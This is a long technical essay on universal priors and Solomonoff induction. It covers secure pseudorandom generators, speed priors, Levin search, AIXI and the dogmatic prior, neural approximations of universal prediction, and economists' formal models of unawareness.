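A generator is secure if no feasible test can tell its output from real coin flips noticeably better than chance. A test or predictor is feasible if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. In 1982 Andrew Yao showed that a generator is secure exactly when no feasible predictor can forecast its next bit noticeably better than by guessing.

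Secure generators exist only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Finzi and colleagues treat the existence of one-way functions as a conjecture, and the example depends on it. The example also assumes that nobody has a shortcut for this particular generator, because the definition of a secure generator concerns what happens as seeds get longer and does not strictly apply to one generator with 128-bit seeds.

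Finzi and colleagues analyze how such a stream looks to an observer with limited time. They consider all programs that run within a time limit and assign probabilities to the possible streams. The best program minimizes its own length plus the average number of bits needed to encode the stream using its probabilities. Its length measures the structure that the observer can learn, which they call epiplexity, and the encoding bits measure the remaining randomness. They prove that for a secure generator, the randomness is almost the full million bits and the learnable structure is close to zero, so the best program in effect treats each bit as a fair coin flip.

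The program with the correct seed is short and fast, but it doesn't win this contest because the observer has to choose a program before anyone draws the seed. The observer could easily run the correct program, so the only difficulty is finding it.

### Priors that charge for running time

Several researchers have proposed versions of the universal prior that take running time into account. Leonid Levin's measure of complexity, Kt, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

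Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p + log₂ of the steps p takes to print x)

Doubling the running time therefore adds as much to this measure as one extra bit of program. Levin's search tries programs in an order that matches the measure. In phase i, it runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i − length of p) steps. In phase 10, a 10-bit program gets one step, a 9-bit program gets two, and a 1-bit program gets 512. A program that prints x does so in phase i exactly when its length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most i.

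If the generator needs a billion steps (about 2^30) to produce the million bits, the search finds the correct program in phase 1,158. The search takes about 2^(k+1) · (k − 1) steps through phase k. A machine performing 10^18 steps a second would reach only phase 121 in 10^13 years, the time it would take to try all the seeds. Someone who already knows the generator has a far smaller search, because they only need to find the seed.

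Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior turns the same idea into probabilities. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, compare it with a variant of their own, in which each program that prints x contributes

2^-length(p) / (steps p takes to print x)

Schmidhuber's version counts the length twice but is otherwise the same up to a constant factor. The variant gives the million-bit stream a probability of at least 2^-1158, so it would lose at most 1,158 bits, about 30 more than the bound for the universal mixture. Schmidhuber's prior would lose at most about 2,286 bits, plus a constant.

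A speed prior can predict poorly when a pattern is slow to compute. The allowance for a hypothesis grows with the logarithm of its running time. If the time needed to print a sequence doubles with every symbol, the allowance grows by one bit per symbol, which is no better than guessing. For sequences that a deterministic program can produce in polynomial time, the number of errors grows only logarithmically under both priors. Filan and colleagues left open whether Schmidhuber's prior also predicts well when chance is involved.

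Unlike the universal prior, the speed priors are computable, but the best methods that Filan and colleagues found take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for their own. They also prove, with a construction much like Putnam's, that neither prior is computable in polynomial time in general. Schmidhuber's prior can be computed in polynomial time when the sequence is quick to produce, but their bound on that time contains the factor 2^(2 × length of the program), which is 2^2256 for a program of 1,128 bits. A much faster method is unlikely, since anyone who could calculate either prior's forecasts quickly could predict the stream, and the generator would not be secure.

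Hutter proposed a bounded version of AIXI, called AIXItl, which sets fixed limits on the length of programs and their running time per round. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. The agent admits a program only if it can find a proof, within a length limit, that the program never overestimates its reward. Each round, it runs all the admitted programs and follows the one with the highest estimate. This excludes programs that are too long or too slow, and also good programs whose estimates have no short proof. A length limit of 100 bits would permanently exclude any program with the seed written into it. A limit of 1,128 bits would admit some of them, but the agent might have to run up to about 2^1128 programs every round.

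### A list of hypotheses that grows

An agent that runs programs in Levin's order has considered only finitely many of them at any moment. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, the search finishes phase 30 after about a minute, having started about two billion programs, none longer than 30 bits. After a day it has finished phase 40 and started about two trillion. It needs most of a year to finish phase 48. These counts overstate how many programs the agent has considered, because the longest programs in each phase have run for only one step and may not have printed anything.

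Only programs that have printed something can affect the agent's forecasts. When another one matches the data, the agent can add it just as an agent could have added general relativity in 1915. In this respect the agent's awareness grows with every phase, although its prior, as a formula, never changes. (What an agent should do if it has already committed itself to a plan when its list grows is a separate problem.)

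This growth is more orderly than the growth of scientific theories. Nobody in 1900 could have known when general relativity would be proposed, but the agent knows which strings of bits it will try next, when it will try them and how much prior weight they have. It still can't learn what a string predicts without running it as a program.

### Limited computation or unawareness?

Advocates of the completeness claim can say that the agent facing the generator merely lacks computing power. Suppose the agent is a cryptographer who knows the generator but not the seed. The cryptographer can refer to the hypothesis "this generator, with some seed", assign it a 50% probability, and write down any particular seed. If someone reveals the correct seed, the cryptographer can check it almost immediately. Darwin could do none of this with common-cause heredity. The cryptographer is more like a mathematician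 who understands a conjecture but has not found a proof.

Having this hypothesis in mind can also change what the cryptographer does. Suppose a stranger offers to bet, at a million to one, that they can predict the next 100 symbols. Someone who is sure the stream comes from a fair coin should accept, since the stranger's chance of success is 1 in 2^100. The cryptographer also gives each possible next symbol a probability of one half, but should decline because the stranger may have the seed.

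However, a hypothesis that an agent has never evaluated contributes as little to its forecasts as one it has never conceived. The cryptographer's forecasts of the stream are the same as they would be if the correct seed had zero weight. When somebody reveals the seed, the forecasts jump from one half to near certainty, even though the cryptographer has seen no new symbols. This looks much like what happens when someone proposes a new theory that explains old evidence.

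The reply that the agent can name the class also proves too much. If understanding "some seed" were enough to make an agent aware of every seed, understanding "some program" should be enough to make it aware of every computable hypothesis. Nobody would be unaware of anything that falls under a phrase they understand. Darwin, for example, would count as aware of the actual mechanism of heredity because he could have said "some mechanism of heredity".

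The cryptographer is aware of all 2^128 seeds if awareness only requires being able to refer to a hypothesis. Romanovskiy's definition requires having considered it, so under that definition the cryptographer is unaware of nearly all of them.

It seems best to treat the known generator as a case of limited computation. The cryptographer knows what form the answer will take, how to check it and roughly how much work it would take to find. An agent that has never heard of the generator and works through programs in order knows none of this. It knows only that some program may fit, and until it reaches the right one, its position is hard to distinguish from unawareness. The completeness claim applies equally to both agents, because the same 1,128-bit program is in the class for both.

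### Networks trained on random programs

One way to approximate a universal prior without searching through programs is to train a neural network on the outputs of many random programs, in the hope that it learns to predict new outputs. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Learning Universal Predictors*. The universal mixture can be constructed by running programs chosen by coin flips, so a network that predicted the outputs of such programs as well as possible would make the same forecasts as the mixture.

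To make this practical, each program was limited to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 symbols of output. The networks trained on about 64 million sequences. Larger networks predicted better, and all of them beat a rough benchmark based on the lengths of the programs that generated the data. Their predictions were worse on the outputs of longer programs. Some networks also did slightly better than chance on tasks they hadn't trained on, such as reversing a string. Grau-Moya and colleagues could not guarantee that the networks had acquired the universality of Solomonoff's method.

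Training a network on the outputs of random programs would not prepare it for the generator's stream, because a particular 1,128-bit program comes up only about once in 2^1128 random programs. Training on the same generator's outputs from other seeds wouldn't help either, since the trained network would still be a feasible predictor, and the generator is designed to look random to any feasible predictor.

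### How close the approximations come

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) argues that language models already approximate Solomonoff's method when they predict the next piece of text. In a weak sense this must be true, since even Laplace's rule counts as such an approximation. Sterkenburg makes a similar complaint about research showing that neural networks favour functions that common compression methods can describe briefly. He finds the result interesting but sees little point in calling this preference a stand-in for Solomonoff's prior, and would rather ask which kinds of data it suits.

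More informative tests compare a network with the exact Bayesian predictor on sources simple enough that the right answer can be calculated. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. Networks closely match the exact forecasts for coins of unknown bias, for coins whose bias changes at unknown moments, and for sources in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. But networks of the type used in language models fail badly on the third kind of source when the sequences are four times as long as those in training, while the exact predictor still works well. Large language models also systematically violate a condition that Bayesian forecasts must satisfy.

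It is hard to tell which hypotheses a trained network covers. In theory, if a task had zero weight in the training data, no prompt can make an ideally trained network settle on it, just as no evidence can revive the trickster's rule. Yet a language model trained on text compressed small pieces of images to 48% of their size, while the image format PNG reached 62%. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether such broad training data already covers tasks that seem new, or whether the networks' built-in tendencies let them go beyond the data. Bushnaq's *From SLT to AIT* (2025) derives a bound on prediction error that also holds for data unlike the training data, but the bound applies to Bayesian learning over networks, which ordinary training at best approximates. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, conclude that the gap between today's models and Solomonoff's method is large and will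 never close completely.

A predictor can be very close to the universal mixture on average and still fail completely on a particular source. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider a predictor that loses on average at most η bits more than the mixture on sequences drawn from the mixture. The predictor's squared errors, averaged over all sources and weighted by the prior, exceed the mixture's by at most about 0.69η. But on a single source of description length K, the total error can be on the order of η · 2^K.

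Their construction works for the generator's stream. Take a predictor that copies the universal mixture, except that after any sequence beginning with the stream's first 2,000 bits, it assigns probability 1/2 to each possible next bit. A sequence drawn from the mixture begins with those 2,000 bits with probability about 2^-1128, assuming they have no description much shorter than 1,128 bits. Each altered forecast adds at most one bit of loss, so a million of them raise the average loss by at most about 2^-1108 bits. No test of average performance could detect this difference, but the predictor does no better than chance on the rest of the stream.

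Li and Teng also suggest a remedy, which is to raise a rare family of sources to 1% of the training data. The average error on that family then depends on 100η, however rare the family was before. Developers can use this to protect tasks they know to be important, but they have to think of the family first. Even that would not be enough for a secure generator, because the guarantee assumes that the network comes close to the new mixture. The mixture would predict the stream almost perfectly after a few hundred symbols, which no feasible network can do.

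## A rule that has no short description

The generator's program was short, but no feasible search could find it. Some rules have no short program, so a simplicity prior gives them almost no weight, even though anyone can learn them from examples.

Suppose a warehouse holds 1,000 kinds of objects, and the staff send each kind to the left or the right according to a table that somebody made by tossing a coin 1,000 times. There are 2^1000 possible tables but fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one table in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the 1,000-bit table. The prior weight of this table is therefore about 2^-1000, or 10^-301.

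Three agents come to the warehouse. A skeptic is certain that a fresh coin toss decides where each object goes, and gives every table zero weight. An apprentice has a universal prior and watches the staff sort one object of each kind, then another of each kind, 2,000 objects in all. A visitor has the same prior as the apprentice but must make a single decision before seeing anything.

In the first round, the apprentice can only guess and loses about one bit per object, as the skeptic does. If the coin hypothesis again takes 10 bits, it starts far ahead of the table, as it did with the generator's stream, but after all 2,000 objects the table leads by 2^1010 to one. The apprentice predicts almost the whole second round correctly and loses about 1,000 bits in total, which is what the log-loss bound allows. The skeptic loses 2,000 bits and will keep losing one per object.

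The apprentice could do this with a notebook, learning the table one entry at a time. The generator's seed can't be learned piece by piece, because the stream doesn't show whether a guess is partly right.

Suppose a lottery sells one ticket for each possible table, at a dollar each, and the ticket with the correct table wins. The visitor should buy a ticket if its weight times the prize exceeds a dollar, so a prize of a million dollars might justify buying "everything left" and a few other simple patterns. The correct ticket is worth buying only if the prize is at least about 2^1000 dollars, which is about 10^221 dollars for every atom in the observable universe. The visitor, like the skeptic, would not buy the correct ticket at any prize that anyone could pay, and might as well never have thought of that table.

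### Where a tiny weight still matters

Suppose someone offers the visitor a complete log of past sortings before the draw. The visitor gives some weight to the short rule "each kind goes where it went last time". If that rule takes 15 bits (an invented figure) and the prize is a million dollars, the log is worth about 30 dollars to the visitor and nothing to the skeptic, who thinks past tosses carry no information about future ones.

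The same short rule would work as well for the apprentice as the table does, since it loses one bit on each new kind and nothing on repeats. So a universal prior can give every random table negligible weight and still prepare an agent to learn any of them. The negligible weight amounts to unawareness only when the agent has to act before it can make observations.

Many human concepts are partly like the table. Every French noun is masculine or feminine, and although endings give hints, learners have to memorize the gender of many nouns. Once they know the genders, other rules become short, such as "adjectives agree with their nouns." For someone who doesn't know them, a full account of which adjective form goes with which noun has to include the whole list of genders.

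Conditional description length, which Rathmanner and Hutter write K(H | c), is the length of the shortest description of H when the machine also receives c as input. Suppose a second warehouse uses the same table with left and right swapped. Its rule takes about 1,000 bits to describe from scratch but perhaps 20 bits given the table, so its weight rises from 2^-1000 to about one in a million. A visitor who had worked at the first warehouse would buy the correct ticket at the second if the prize were a little more than a million dollars.

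An ideal agent doesn't have to make this adjustment separately, because its past observations already contain the table. Hutter's sharper error bound, the one that takes account of n past observations x, makes this precise:

future expected error ≤ (K(μ | x) + K(n)) ln 2 + a constant

μ is again the rule that generates the data. If past observations contain most of the information needed to describe μ, few prediction errors remain.

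Merely showing the visitor the table would have a similar effect, because "the staff use the table I have just seen" is a short hypothesis. To an observer, this looks just like awareness growth, because the visitor hears of a possibility and immediately starts to take it seriously, although it was in the hypothesis class all along.

### Prizes that grow faster than weights shrink

A large enough prize would make even the correct ticket worth buying, and a universal prior gives weight to hypotheses about enormous prizes. A program needs only a few dozen more bits to specify 2^1000 dollars than to specify one dollar, and a few dozen more turn 2^1000 into 2^(2^1000). If each step takes 30 bits, it divides the weight by about a billion but multiplies the prize by a far larger factor.

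De Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that this can make expected utility meaningless. In the proof, an agent chooses a number k to feed into an unknown environment, and its utility depends on the number that comes out. The agent gives positive weight to every computable environment that fits its observations. The expected utility of k is the sum of weight times utility over all these environments.

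Let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs produces from k. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. The weights cannot shrink as fast as B grows, because de Blanc assumes that they stay above some positive computable function, as universal weights do. So if the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, infinitely many environments fit all the observations and have a utility whose absolute value is at least 1 divided by the environment's weight. Each of them adds at least 1 or at most −1 to the sum, so the sum does not converge. This is true for every k the agent has not already tried, and the agent has no way to compare these values of k. De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities exactly when it is bounded.

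Two years later, de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents that interact with an environment repeatedly and value the whole sequence of their perceptions. One way to avoid this result, according to the paper, is to use a smaller hypothesis class, but that would give some computable environments zero weight and so abandon the completeness claim. Another is to use a utility function that no program can compute, which has little practical use for building an agent.

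De Blanc suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest remedy. But if utility runs from 0 to 1, a hypothesis with weight 2^-1000 can change the difference in expected utility between two actions by at most 2^-1000, so it affects the choice only when the two are almost exactly tied. Bounding utility therefore lets the agent make decisions again, but it also makes the visitor's neglect of the table permanent, however large the prize.

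### A machine on which the table costs one bit

The figure of 1,000 bits assumes an ordinary universal machine. Defenders of description length usually answer worries about this choice with the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The bound holds because each machine can run the other's programs if it first receives a translator, and c is the length of the longer translator. The constant is the same for every x, but it depends on the two machines. Sterkenburg points out that if someone fixes x first and then chooses the machines, the difference "can be literally anything".

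Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, gives a construction that works for the warehouse. Take an ordinary universal machine and build a new one that follows two rules:

- If the program is the single bit 0, output the table.
- If the program begins with 1, run the rest of it on the ordinary machine.

The new machine is universal because it can run every ordinary program with one extra bit added. On this machine, the table has a description length of 1 and a weight of one half. The invariance theorem still holds, with a constant of about 1,000, because a program that simulates the new machine on the ordinary one must contain the whole table. A visitor who measured description length on the new machine would buy the correct ticket for any prize above two dollars.

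A change of vocabulary has much the same effect. If we call an object "regular" when it goes where the table sends it, the staff's rule becomes "everything is regular", while "everything goes left" becomes a list of which of the 1,000 kinds are regular.

The total losses of the two machines' mixtures can differ by at most about 1,000 bits on any sequence, however long. This limits the damage for an agent that only predicts, but not for one that acts.

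### The dogmatic prior

A designer can make AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, follow almost any rule of behaviour by choosing a suitable universal prior. Leike and Hutter (2015) call such a prior the dogmatic prior in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

Take any computable policy π, such as "put every object on the left", and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Now imagine a punishing environment ν. While the agent follows π, ν behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture ξ. After a single deviation, it gives a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter combine the two:

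ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

The result is still a universal mixture, because everything in ξ keeps a positive weight. With ε = 0.01, an agent that uses ξ′, which we call the dogmatist, starts out favoring the punishing environment by 100 to one.

Suppose the dogmatist works in the warehouse and earns a reward of 1 for each object it puts on the correct side. As long as it puts everything on the left, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it observes, so Bayes's rule never changes the odds of 100 to one. Deviating would earn nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected reward is less than 0.01. Staying on the left earns about 0.5 on average, because the table sends about half the kinds there. The dogmatist therefore never tries the right, even though one unpunished object there would reduce the probability of the punishing environment to zero.

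The dogmatist predicts very well. Leike and Hutter note that while AIXI follows a policy, its expectations about that policy's rewards converge to the truth. After one round, the dogmatist can predict that the next object of a certain kind will earn nothing if placed on the left, but it still puts the object there. It also gives about one per cent weight to the ordinary mixture, under which the right may well be harmless, but this affects its behaviour no more than a weight of zero would. The player in matching pennies who never switched to tails had a prior of this kind.

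The result covers every computable policy that keeps earning more than a small minimum. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly but sticks to a policy that gets only a third right, which is worse than random guessing. They also show that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", some universal prior makes AIXI earn almost the same reward as that policy in every environment. So AIXI has no counterpart to the invariance theorem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes that don't contain the mixture. It gives each environment a twin that punishes deviation from the policy and puts most of the weight on the twin.

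The exception is a dogmatist that cares only about its next reward. Once it is sure that an object will earn nothing on the left, it has nothing to lose, so it tries the right.

### Is there a natural machine?

Rathmanner and Hutter regard machines with built-in strings as "more of a philosophical nuisance" than a real difficulty. Somebody would have to know the table already to build it into a machine. They suggest calling a machine natural if some agreed reference machine can imitate it with a short translator. This rules out the machine on which the table has a one-bit description, since its translator contains the whole table. But they concede that nobody has agreed on a reference machine, and that choosing the most natural machine as the reference would be circular.

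The test also fails to exclude simple dogmas. By Leike and Hutter's figures, an ordinary machine can imitate the dogmatic one given little more than descriptions of itself, the policy and ε. Translation in the other direction takes about −log₂ ε bits, or 7 bits for ε = 0.01. The policy "put everything on the left" has a very short description, so both translators are short. Leike and Hutter say we should consider the dogmatic machine unnatural, which seems right, but the length of its translators can't be the reason.

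Müller tried to find natural machines without choosing a reference machine, using a random walk among universal machines. At each step the current machine receives a random bit, and the walk moves to whatever machine it imitates after reading that bit. Contrived machines are hard to imitate, so the walk should rarely visit them, and the share of time it spent at each machine could serve as that machine's weight. But these shares never settle. Müller constructs an endless chain of machines along which the probability of moving to the next machine keeps rising, and the walk can follow this chain forever.

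Müller also argues that every other attempt must leave some ambiguity, because one can always rename the outputs. One cannot tell from how machines emulate each other whether "left" and "right" or "regular" and "irregular" are the proper terms.

Averaging over all machines doesn't help either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* proves that a weighted average of universal mixtures is itself a universal mixture, so its predictions still depend on the machines' weights. The paper also notes that updating such an average on data is equivalent to switching to a different universal machine, so an agent that has learned the table has in effect acquired a machine on which the table is short.

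A more modest reply is to give up looking for the right machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the field's usual practice as proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine, and proposes to treat its own theory's predictions the same way. This seems the most defensible position, but it leaves the universal prior with no definite implications for a single decision made without evidence. The claim that the apprentice will eventually learn the table holds on every machine, but the claim that the visitor should ignore the correct ticket depends on which machine is chosen.

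### Background knowledge and more data

Hutter's main remedy is to give the agent all existing scientific knowledge as background. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) calls this "a kind of grand transfer learning scheme". It helps because differences between machines matter most for short sequences, and any sequence becomes long once this knowledge is placed before it.

This should work well for hypotheses that draw on known concepts, like the rule at the second warehouse. It doesn't help with the first table, because science contains no information about those coin tosses, so K(table | science) is still about 1,000. *Universal Learning Theory* claims less sensitivity only to "reasonable" machines, a necessary qualification because one can design a contrived machine after seeing the background knowledge. Reading about science would not help the dogmatist either, because while it keeps everything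 on the left, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture give the same probability to any text it might read.

*Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* (2013) treats the dependence on a machine as an advantage. Designers don't want a completely unbiased agent, and they can choose a machine that builds in what they know and reduces the training data the agent needs. This is sensible advice for designers who know the table, but it depends on their awareness rather than the agent's.

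More data solves the problem for prediction, at least for ideal agents in a computable world, because the predictions of any two universal mixtures almost surely converge there. Neth's dilemma shows that computable approximations lose this guarantee. More data helps with choosing actions only if the agent tries some that it currently considers unwise. Meulemans and colleagues still cite the dogmatic prior as a notable failure of AIXI, and suggest adding exploration such as Thompson sampling.

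Leike and Hutter discuss another method, Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which adds periods of exploration. Whatever machine is used, the average gap between its policy's value and the best value it could still achieve shrinks to zero in every environment in the class. But an agent can also close this gap by falling into a trap, where no action can get much reward any more. BayesExp also has to take exploratory actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. In the warehouse, it would soon put an object on the right and find out that nothing bad happens, but it would also put one there if doing so really did set off an explosion.

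## The dog that did not bark and the economists' definition of unawareness

A weight of 2^-1000 may or may not amount to unawareness, depending on what the word means. Economists have tried to define it exactly, partly because people who sign contracts often fail to foresee what later goes wrong. Their standard example comes from "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears from its stable at night. Holmes points out that the stable's dog did nothing. It would have barked at a stranger, so it must have known the visitor. Nobody else had given the silence any thought. (Economists usually cast Dr Watson as the one who misses the clue, but Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, note that Holmes is talking to Inspector Gregory.)

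Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, add a cat to the story. The dog barks if a man breaks in, and the cat howls if a strange dog gets in. Watson draws the right conclusion from a bark or a howl, but when he hears nothing, it doesn't occur to him that neither intruder came.

### States, events and knowledge

A state is a complete description of one way things might be, and the state space Ω is the set of all states. Watson's state space has three: a human intruder (a), a canine intruder (b) and no intruder (c). An event is a set of states, so "there was an intruder" is {a, b}. The opposite of an event E, written ¬E, contains every state not in E.

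In state a, Watson considers only a possible, and in state b only b. In state c he learns nothing and considers all three possible. He knows an event if it contains every state he considers possible, and K(E) is the set of states in which he knows E. (This K is unrelated to description length.)

State a is the only state in which Watson knows that there was a human intruder, so ¬K({a}) is {b, c}. In b he also knows that he doesn't know it, because the cat has howled, which rules out a. In c he doesn't know it and doesn't know that he doesn't know it. Someone who is ignorant in the ordinary sense, such as a person wondering whether it is raining, by contrast knows that they don't know. Several economists had therefore suggested that states like c represent unawareness.

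Dekel and colleagues found a flaw in this suggestion. Let U(E) be the set of states in which Watson doesn't know E, doesn't know that he doesn't know it, and so on. Then U({a}) is {c}, as intended. But U({c}) is empty, because Watson never knows {c} and always knows that he doesn't. So on a quiet night he is unaware of the human intruder but aware of the event "I am unaware of the human intruder".

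### The theorem

Dekel and colleagues then let unawareness be any operator U that meets certain conditions, without deriving it from K. The theorem uses four conditions, which apply to every event E.

- **Plausibility:** U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). Someone who is unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that they don't know it. A doctor in 1948 who had never conceived of AIDS did not think "I don't know whether this patient has AIDS".
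- **KU introspection:** KU(E) = ∅. Nobody knows that they are unaware of the particular event E, although they may know that they are unaware of something.
- **AU introspection:** U(E) ⊆ UU(E). Someone who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.
- **Necessitation:** K(Ω) = Ω. In every state, the agent knows whatever is true in all states.

The proof takes four steps.

1. By AU introspection, U(E) lies within UU(E).
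2. U(E) is itself an event, so plausibility applies to it, and UU(E) lies within ¬K¬KU(E).
3. By KU introspection, KU(E) is empty. Its opposite is therefore Ω, and ¬K¬KU(E) equals ¬K(Ω).
4. By necessitation, K(Ω) is Ω, so ¬K(Ω) is empty.

U(E) lies within an empty set, so it is empty too, and nobody is ever unaware of anything.

Necessitation looks like the easiest condition to drop, but dropping it is not enough by itself. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, reasonably argues that genuine unawareness violates necessitation, so one can't use it to refute the standard model, and proposes a revised version. Even without necessitation, the first three steps show that an agent who is unaware of anything fails to know Ω, the event that contains all others. If knowing an event implies knowing every event that contains it, such an agent knows nothing.

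A milder condition requires only that someone who is aware of the dog know that it either barked or didn't. In a standard state space, this is the same event as "the cat howled or didn't", because both are true in every state. An agent who knows one therefore knows the other, even if they have never thought of the cat. Dekel and colleagues prove that under this condition, anyone unaware of one event is unaware of every event and knows nothing.

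They trace the problem to using the same states as both the modeller's descriptions of how the world might be and Watson's own. If Watson has never thought of the dog barking, his descriptions should leave it out, so that in them it is neither true nor false that the dog barked.

### Two ways to make room for unawareness

*Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) illustrates the two main solutions with the sale of a company whose shares are worth $100. A possible lawsuit would take $20 off the value of each share, and a possible innovation would add $20. The owner has thought only of the lawsuit and the buyer only of the innovation, and each knows that the other has missed the possibility they have thought of.

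Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's 1988 solution keeps one space with four states, one for each combination of lawsuit and innovation. A separate awareness operator lists the statements each person has in mind in each state. The owner's list contains only statements about the lawsuit. Someone explicitly knows a statement if it is true in all the states they consider possible and is on their list. If it is true in all those states but not on their list, they know it only implicitly.

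Schipper finds implicit knowledge hard to interpret, because it is like saying that Newton knew the theory of relativity without being aware of it. It could mean what the owner would know after becoming aware of the innovation, but whatever made the owner aware might also change what the owner knows. The model is also more useful to an outsider than to the people it describes, because a buyer who studied it would learn about the lawsuit.

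Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2005), in *Interactive Unawareness*, replace the single space with a lattice, a family of spaces ordered by how much they can express. In the example, the richest space describes both the lawsuit and the innovation, one poorer space describes only the lawsuit, another describes only the innovation, and the poorest describes neither. Every state in a richer space has a counterpart in each poorer one, with some details removed.

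In every state, the owner considers only states in the lawsuit space possible. The owner therefore believes the buyer is thinking in the bottom space, where nothing can change the price. So a sale at $100 looks attractive to both sides, because the owner thinks the shares are worth $80 or $100 and the buyer thinks they are worth $100 or $120.

The proof now fails at its third step. In the lattice, the opposite of an event contains only states that can express the event. For the innovation, the third step therefore produces the set of states that can express it, instead of the set of all states. The owner doesn't know that set, because every state the owner considers possible lies outside it.

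### The universal prior's single space

A universal prior assigns probabilities to sets of infinite bit sequences. These sequences form a standard state space, with each sequence as one state. Suppose an ideal agent has seen n bits, and say that it knows an event if it assigns it probability 1. This definition requires rescaling the mixture so that its probabilities add up to one. What the agent knows depends only on those n bits, so "the agent knows E" is also a set of sequences.

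For such an agent, plausibility alone rules out unawareness. After seeing n bits, the agent is certain of the same events on every sequence that begins with those bits. So if it isn't certain of E on one of these sequences, it isn't certain of E on any of them. It gives these sequences a total probability of 1, so it knows that it doesn't know E. But plausibility requires an unaware agent not to know this, so U(E) is empty.

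This argument doesn't depend on the weights, so it applies equally to an agent that uses Laplace's rule and to the skeptic in the warehouse, whose only hypothesis was a fair coin. By this standard, even the skeptic isn't unaware of anything. The absence of unawareness therefore follows from the decision to describe the agent with one space of complete sequences, not from the breadth of the universal class, and it isn't evidence about what agents can conceive.

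A defender could answer that the skeptic gives zero weight to hypotheses that a universal agent takes seriously. That is true and matters for learning, but it is a difference in belief. One could also place the universal prior on the richest space of a lattice and let the agent think in a poorer one. The prior would then give the modeller's probability for each sequence, and Darwin could be thinking in a space that cannot express heredity by common cause.

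### A rich space with a coarse partition

Fritz and Lederman think economists have drawn too strong a conclusion from the theorem. Its conditions have to hold in every state, but some states are in the model only to represent what the agent considers possible, and the conditions may fail in those states.

Their counterexample has four states and can be read as another Watson story. State 1 is a quiet night, and in states 2, 3 and 4 the intruder is a man, a dog or a cat. On a quiet night Watson considers all four states possible but distinguishes only between "intruder" and "no intruder", so he is unaware of the event "a man broke in". All four of the theorem's conditions hold in state 1, but they fail elsewhere. In state 3, Watson knows that the intruder was a dog and that he is unaware of the event "a man broke in". This is absurd, but state 3 need not describe a real night.

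In this model, a partition divides the space into cells that Watson can tell apart, and he is aware of exactly those events he can put together from these cells. On a quiet night, he can even know that he is unaware of something without knowing what.

Fritz and Lederman offer this as a model of two kinds of awareness: paying attention to something, and having the concepts to think of it. Inspector Gregory could easily have thought about a silent dog but didn't. A third kind, being able to process a statement, doesn't fit as well. The cryptographer who knew the generator but not its seed had the necessary concepts and lacked only the means to work out the answer.

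Fritz and Lederman also prove a new impossibility result whose conditions need to hold in only one state. Suppose that being aware of "E and F" requires being aware of E and of F, and that being aware of an event implies being aware of its opposite. In a standard space, E is the same event as "E and Ω", so anyone aware of E is aware of Ω, and therefore of its opposite, the empty event. The empty event is the same as "the empty event and F", so they are also aware of F, whatever F is. Fritz and Lederman reject the first assumption, because a person can think of the contradiction "there is a sheep and there is no sheep" without having the concept of a black hole. In a standard space, that contradiction is the same empty event as "there is a black hole and there is no black hole".

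These arguments do show that a single space can represent unawareness. De Canson's refinement view of awareness growth relies on the same idea. But one also needs a way to update beliefs when the partition becomes finer, and *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont 2021) provides one.

In Piermont's example, a patient gives disease A a probability of 1/2 and diseases B and C 1/4 each. The doctor then explains that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that tests have ruled out C2. The patient had no probability for C2 and so can't simply apply Bayes's rule. Under what Piermont calls extended Bayesianism, the patient first divides C's probability between the variants, perhaps 1/8 each, and then updates by removing C2. Dividing the remaining probabilities by their total, 7/8, gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. The patient could have divided C differently, but A must remain twice as probable as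 B because the news ruled out no part of either.

The method gives much less guidance when the news splits every possibility the patient had in mind. Suppose the doctor tells the patient that they have an enzyme they had never heard of, and that some but not all people with each disease have it. If the patient guesses that 99% of people with B have the enzyme and only 1% of those with A or C, the probability of B rises from 25% to about 97%. Other guesses would make A or C almost certain. Extended Bayesianism allows all of these answers and requires only that anything that had zero probability stays at zero. Piermont compares such news to a paradigm shift.

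An ideal agent with a universal prior would not have to guess, because the prior already gives a probability to every combination of disease and enzyme. But the patient's difficulty came from the partition, which the universal prior doesn't specify. Anyone who says such an agent is aware of everything is assuming that it has the finest possible partition.

Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, shows how much an agent can do with a very coarse one. A naturalist who collects beetles can't assign a probability to a species that nobody has imagined, but can assign one to "the next beetle will be of a new kind" or "the third beetle will be of the same kind as the first". Schipper identifies the patterns of choice that correspond to a rule with two parameters, α and θ. After T beetles of k different kinds, the rule gives

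P(new kind) = (αk + θ) / (T + θ)

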